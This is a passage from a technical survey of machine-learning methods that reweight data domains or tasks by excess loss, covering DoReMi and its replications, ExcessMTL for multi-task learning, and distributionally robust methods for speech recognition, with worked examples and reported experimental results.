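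Zhang and colleagues compare their multi-stage method for MERO to both of these procedures. But DoReMi uses one shared reference, so its objective has the flaw shown in the coin example. A fully trained proxy could do no better than match the reference everywhere, and the initial mixture would already be an equilibrium of the game. The weights moved far from the initial mixture, so they must come from how training proceeds. Xie and colleagues observe that most of the movement happens early, when the proxy still performs worse than the reference.

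DoReMi sets negative token-level excess losses to zero, which also affects the domain weights. If the proxy's loss is 0.5 higher than the reference's on half of a domain's tokens and 0.5 lower on the rest, the average excess loss is zero. After clipping, the average is 0.25, so the domain still gains weight. The weights therefore partly reflect how much the loss gap between the two models varies from token to token.

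The results for different proxy sizes also suggest that the method's success does not depend on solving the robust problem well. The losses below are for the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Source of the proportions | Highest domain loss | Average domain loss |
|---|---|---|
| Default mixture | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| Proxy of 70 million | 1.63 | 1.53 |
| Proxy of 280 million | 1.46 | 1.40 |
| Proxy of 1 billion | 1.58 | 1.54 |

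The largest proxy was worse in all 22 domains than an ordinary model of the same size, yet the domain weights it produced still improved the large model. DoReMi is therefore evidence that excess loss can be useful for choosing a data mixture, but much weaker evidence that minimising the largest excess trains a better network. Subtracting the reference's loss from the proxy's gave higher accuracy than using only the proxy's loss or only the negative of the reference's loss.

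Xie and colleagues also ran the method repeatedly on a second dataset with 8 domains, training each round's reference model on the domain proportions from the previous round. The proportions converged within three rounds. The model from the second round performed about as well as one trained with proportions tuned on the test tasks.

### Replications and successors

Later tests gave mixed results. In *DoGE*, Fan, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2023) ran DoReMi on SlimPajama, a collection with seven domains, and found that its domain weights oscillated strongly. Training the small models for 50,000 steps instead of 10,000 changed the final weights by an average of 0.08 per domain, when an equal split would give each domain only about 0.14. The weights from the shorter run led to slightly lower reasoning accuracy than equal weights did. We would expect the final weights to depend on training length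 in this way if they reflect the path of training.

DoGE needs no reference model. It gives a domain more weight if a gradient step on that domain's text would also reduce the loss on the others. DoGE raised average reasoning accuracy by 1.7 points compared with training on equal proportions of each domain.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared several such methods in *Aioli*, using models with 160 million parameters and six combinations of SlimPajama domains. DoReMi beat equal proportions in three of the six. Its gains were at most 0.4 perplexity points, while its two largest losses were 5.3 and 6.9 points. DoGE beat equal proportions in only one. Chen and colleagues attribute DoReMi's failures to its update rule, in which a domain's weight depends only on its own excess loss, so the rule ignores how much training on one domain helps with another. Their method, Aioli, measures these effects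 during the main run and beat equal proportions in all six cases, by 0.27 points on average.

These comparisons used average perplexity, whereas DoReMi aims to minimise the worst-case excess loss. Average perplexity is still a fair measure, because Xie and colleagues presented DoReMi as a way to improve language models generally.

*DataFlex* (2026) reports a better result for DoReMi, which had the lowest overall loss of the methods compared on a SlimPajama sample. Its advantage was in the two largest domains, which is surprising for a method designed to protect against the worst case. On a larger sample, the full procedure took 1.79 times the computation of a fixed mixture. The extra computation was far above the 8% that Xie and colleagues reported because the small models had a third as many parameters as the final one. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain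 Reweighting* (2026) notes that pretraining usually goes through each text only once, so noisy losses make the domain weights fluctuate, and reaching a stable mixture may require reading much of the dataset.

Most successors to DoReMi no longer subtract a reference model's loss. RegMix, as *CausalMix* (2026) describes it, trains many small models on different data mixtures and uses regression to predict which mixture will work best. *TANDEM* (2026) argues that DoReMi is limited by a reference fixed in advance, and instead chooses proportions to reduce the overall validation loss. It also applies this approach to supervised fine-tuning, the later stage in which a language model learns from example responses.

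Robotics researchers still use excess loss. *ProMix* (2026) trains a proxy model and a reference model to set the mixture of demonstrations a robot learns from. It describes Re-Mix, an earlier adaptation of DoReMi that clearly outperformed both equal and hand-picked proportions. But Re-Mix roughly doubled the compute needed for training, and its experiments did not isolate what the reference model contributed.

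### Estimating the excess from slope and curvature

He, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Multi-Task Learning with Excess Risks*, avoid reference models altogether. Their method, ExcessMTL, trains one network for several tasks, with shared parameters and a separate output part for each task. It estimates each task's excess from the shape of the loss at the current parameters. If the loss is roughly a parabola, its slope and curvature determine how far below the current point the minimum lies. With gradient g and matrix of second derivatives H, the estimate is

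R_i(w) − R_i* ≈ ½ gᵀ H⁻¹ g.

For group 2 in the coin example at w = 0.2, the slope is −0.6 and the curvature is 2, so the estimate is ½ × 0.36/2 = 0.09. This equals the true excess and does not depend on the coin's variance.

Computing H is impractical for a network because it has far too many parameters. He and colleagues replace H with a diagonal matrix whose entries are the square roots of the summed squares of all past gradients, and drop the factor ½. This keeps the computation manageable but changes what the method measures. If a single parameter stayed in place with slope g for t steps, the estimate would be |g|/√t. At w = 0.2, the two groups' estimates would then differ by a factor of 3, while their true excesses differ by a factor of 9.

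Random gradients can also bring noise back into the estimates of excess risk. At w = 0.5, group 2 has no excess, but a single toss gives a slope of 1 or −1 and hence an estimate of 1/√t. Group 1 has a true excess of 0.16 but a lower estimate, 0.8/√t. Averaging each gradient over 100 tosses lowers group 2's estimate to about 0.1/√t, which correctly ranks group 1 above group 2. The method therefore needs reasonably large batches. It also has two problems with neural networks, because the gradient, and hence the estimate, vanishes both at a poor local minimum and on memorised data.

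He and colleagues tested ExcessMTL by replacing a growing share of one task's training labels with random ones, while keeping the test labels correct. In one dataset, MultiMNIST, the network must recognise two handwritten digits in the same image. If 80% of one digit's labels are random, no network can bring its expected cross-entropy below about 2.17, and guessing achieves 2.30. Training can therefore reduce the noisy task's loss by only 0.13, compared with about 2.30 for the clean task, but the noisy task's loss stays higher throughout. Group DRO gave the noisy task most of the weight, and accuracy on the clean digit fell, whereas it hardly changed under ExcessMTL, which gave the noisy task little weight.

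The pattern was similar on Office-Home, which has four kinds of images of everyday objects, and on NYUv2, where the network analyses indoor scenes. When all labels of one Office-Home task were random, every adaptive method except ExcessMTL failed on the clean tasks too. But fixed equal weights did almost as well as ExcessMTL on MultiMNIST, so part of its advantage over the other adaptive methods there came from avoiding the harm that adaptive weights can do.

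He and colleagues also tried a method that chooses task weights using a validation set with correct labels. It still performed badly at high noise levels, because it can give a task a high weight based on the clean validation data and then train on that task's wrong labels.

There is less evidence that the estimates themselves are accurate. On MultiMNIST, they followed the true decline in excess risk only after He and colleagues had rescaled them to fit. When tasks have different loss functions, the method also divides each estimate by its initial value, so a noisy task with little room for improvement starts with the same value as a clean task with much more.

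### Speech losses that are hard to compare

Losses in speech recognition are also not comparable across groups, and recent methods have dealt with this without subtracting a reference model's loss. A common loss, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), is the negative logarithm of the correct transcript's probability, which is summed over all ways of aligning the transcript with the audio. This loss tends to grow with the length of the recording. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025) found in *CTC-DRO* that group DRO gave Spanish a high weight because its recordings were long, although the model recognised Spanish well.

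They write that the ideal loss would adjust for length and count only the excess over each language's irreducible loss. But they consider that irreducible loss too hard to estimate for speech, and simple division by length did not solve the problem. Their method, CTC-DRO, instead compares batches with about the same total duration of audio and damps the weight update. A language with weight q_i and loss L_i has its weight multiplied by

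exp(η L_i / (q_i + α)),

so a language that already has a high weight gains less. With fixed losses, the weights settle where q_i + α is proportional to L_i, provided that every weight stays positive. For two languages with losses of 6 and 4 and α = 0.5, the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, whereas group DRO would eventually put everything on the first. If 3 units of the first language's loss were irreducible and none of the second's, the second would have the larger excess and still get only 0.3. Damping limits the damage from incomparable losses but does not correct the ranking.

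Bartelds and colleagues tested CTC-DRO in 14 settings, mostly with six languages each, and it had the lowest worst-language error in all of them. Group DRO had a higher worst-language error than ordinary training in seven settings and a higher average error in all 14. In the most favourable case, CTC-DRO cut the worst language's character error rate from 97.2% to 51.4%. In a separate test on one set of languages, removing the damping did more harm than removing the matched durations. None of the experiments included estimated references, so they do not show whether subtracting them would have worked better.

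*Distributionally Robust BEST-RQ for Speech Representation Learning* (Khan, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses raw losses. Its groups are four randomly generated codebooks, each of which turns the same unlabelled audio into different prediction targets. A penalty of strength λ pulls the group weights towards equality, so the adversary's best weights are proportional to exp(L_i/λ), where L_i is the loss for codebook i.

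Without the penalty, all the weight went to a codebook with a loss of 3.35, although the others had losses between 3.29 and 3.31. With λ = 1, the average word error rate over five languages was 8.4%, compared with 8.9% for equal weights and 9.1% without the penalty. Khan and colleagues suggest that a hard codebook may be useful because it covers a wider range of sounds. If so, a high minimal loss would be a reason to give the codebook more weight, and subtracting that loss would discard useful information.
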